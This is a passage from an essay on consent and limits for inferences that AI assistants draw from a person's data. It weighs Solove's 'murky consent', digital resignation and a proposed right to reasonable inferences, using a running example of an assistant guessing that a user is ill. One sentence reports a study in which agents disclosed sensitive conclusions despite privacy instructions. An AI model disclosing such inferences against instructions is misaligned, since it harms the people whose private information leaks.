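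If consent were abolished, somebody else would have to decide for Alice which sources her assistant may read, and Solove himself rejects this as too controlling. In later work, he argues for keeping consent but giving it less power. He warns that stricter forms of consent can backfire, because a company with a record of someone's explicit agreement may feel entitled to do more with the data. OpenAI's defence in the privacy suit described earlier shows how a company can use such agreement.

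### The case for respecting a trade

Many people want what a multi-source assistant offers. Someone with failing memory might gladly give up privacy for an assistant that knows her appointments, medicines and relatives. Someone with a long illness might want it to notice a pattern her doctors missed. Solove accepts that some people want companies to track their location, or happily trade data for discounts, and he writes that autonomy requires some freedom to choose badly. We let people smoke and take out foolish loans, which seem like worse choices than letting an assistant read a calendar.

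The mostly calm reactions in the ChatGPT study fit this view. Participants were more willing to let the platform use an inference when it seemed useful, as one would expect if they were weighing benefits against drawbacks.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer a different explanation in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). They argue that many people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and that companies encourage this feeling, for example with soothing language and confusing policies. In an earlier survey of about 1,500 Americans, Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. People who feel this way press "Agree" as readily as people who are happy to share their data.

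Resignation can't fully explain how people respond to assistants. The survey was about marketers, whom few people seek out, while connecting photos to ChatGPT is optional. Participants who were simply resigned would also have had little reason to object to advertisers while accepting the platform. Still, the participant who said they had "signed away that violation" may have been resigned as well as making a trade.

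Whether to respect a trade also depends on whether the person made it knowingly. The phone study suggests that many people would choose differently once they had seen what their data reveals, so their earlier choices are poor evidence of what they want. This is a reason to inform people, but not a reason to overrule them afterwards. If Alice has seen the hospital example and still wants the assistant to read everything, it is hard to see who should stop her, as long as the conclusions are about her and stay where she expects them to.

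### The case for limits on inference

Some scholars would let people consent only within limits that apply to everyone. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes such limits for high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the purpose, and why the method is reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

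If the assistant guessed that Alice had cancer while looking for a free afternoon, the company would have trouble justifying the guess under the second question, because the assistant doesn't need a diagnosis to find a gap in a calendar. The company might be able to justify it if Alice had asked why she felt sick every third week. The same conclusion from the same data could therefore be acceptable in one task and not in the other, much as contextual integrity would suggest.

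Solove calls his version "murky consent". He thinks most privacy consent is somewhere between real agreement and none, so it should give companies only a weak licence, subject to four duties:

- They must ask in a way that suits the risk, with stronger warnings and pauses where more is at stake.
- They must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect, whatever the notice contains.
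- They must put the person's interests ahead of their own.
- They must not expose the person or society to unreasonable risk.

He compares this to ordinary safety law. People may choose to become firefighters, but they can't agree to buy dangerously flammable products. For Alice, the duties would probably allow an assistant to soften an email because it guesses she is ill, but forbid it from selling that guess to an insurer, even if she had clicked "Agree" on a notice that mentioned insurers.

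Limits are the best way to handle cases where consent fails. They protect Alice's sister, who was never asked, and they still apply when a new model can infer more from old photos. They also seem to match what people want. Given how participants in the ChatGPT study felt about advertisers, most people would probably welcome a rule against passing inferences to advertisers without a separate agreement.

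Enforcing the limits would be much harder. Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote about systems that make the same kind of inference about everyone, such as a bank's credit score. A language model can produce new conclusions with every answer, and no company could justify each one beforehand. A regulator could instead ignore passing guesses and set rules for storing an inference, sharing it, or using it in a decision about someone. Even that would need better technology, because when Qiao and colleagues tested agents, privacy instructions did little to stop them from disclosing sensitive conclusions.

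Solove relies on common norms to decide what is reasonable, but few exist yet for a machine that reads a person's whole inbox, and companies will do much to shape them. He also treats the right to withdraw consent as a safeguard people can always use. Withdrawal works for a newsletter but less well for an inference that remains after the photo it came from is gone, which is one reason to restrict how companies store inferences.

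A strict limit could also take away what some people value most. A rule that assistants must never infer illness could keep an assistant from spotting a dangerous pattern in someone's symptoms. The person could lift the limit by asking for that kind of help, as a patient does by going to a doctor. But the protection would then depend on consent again, and the person would still need to understand roughly what they were asking for.
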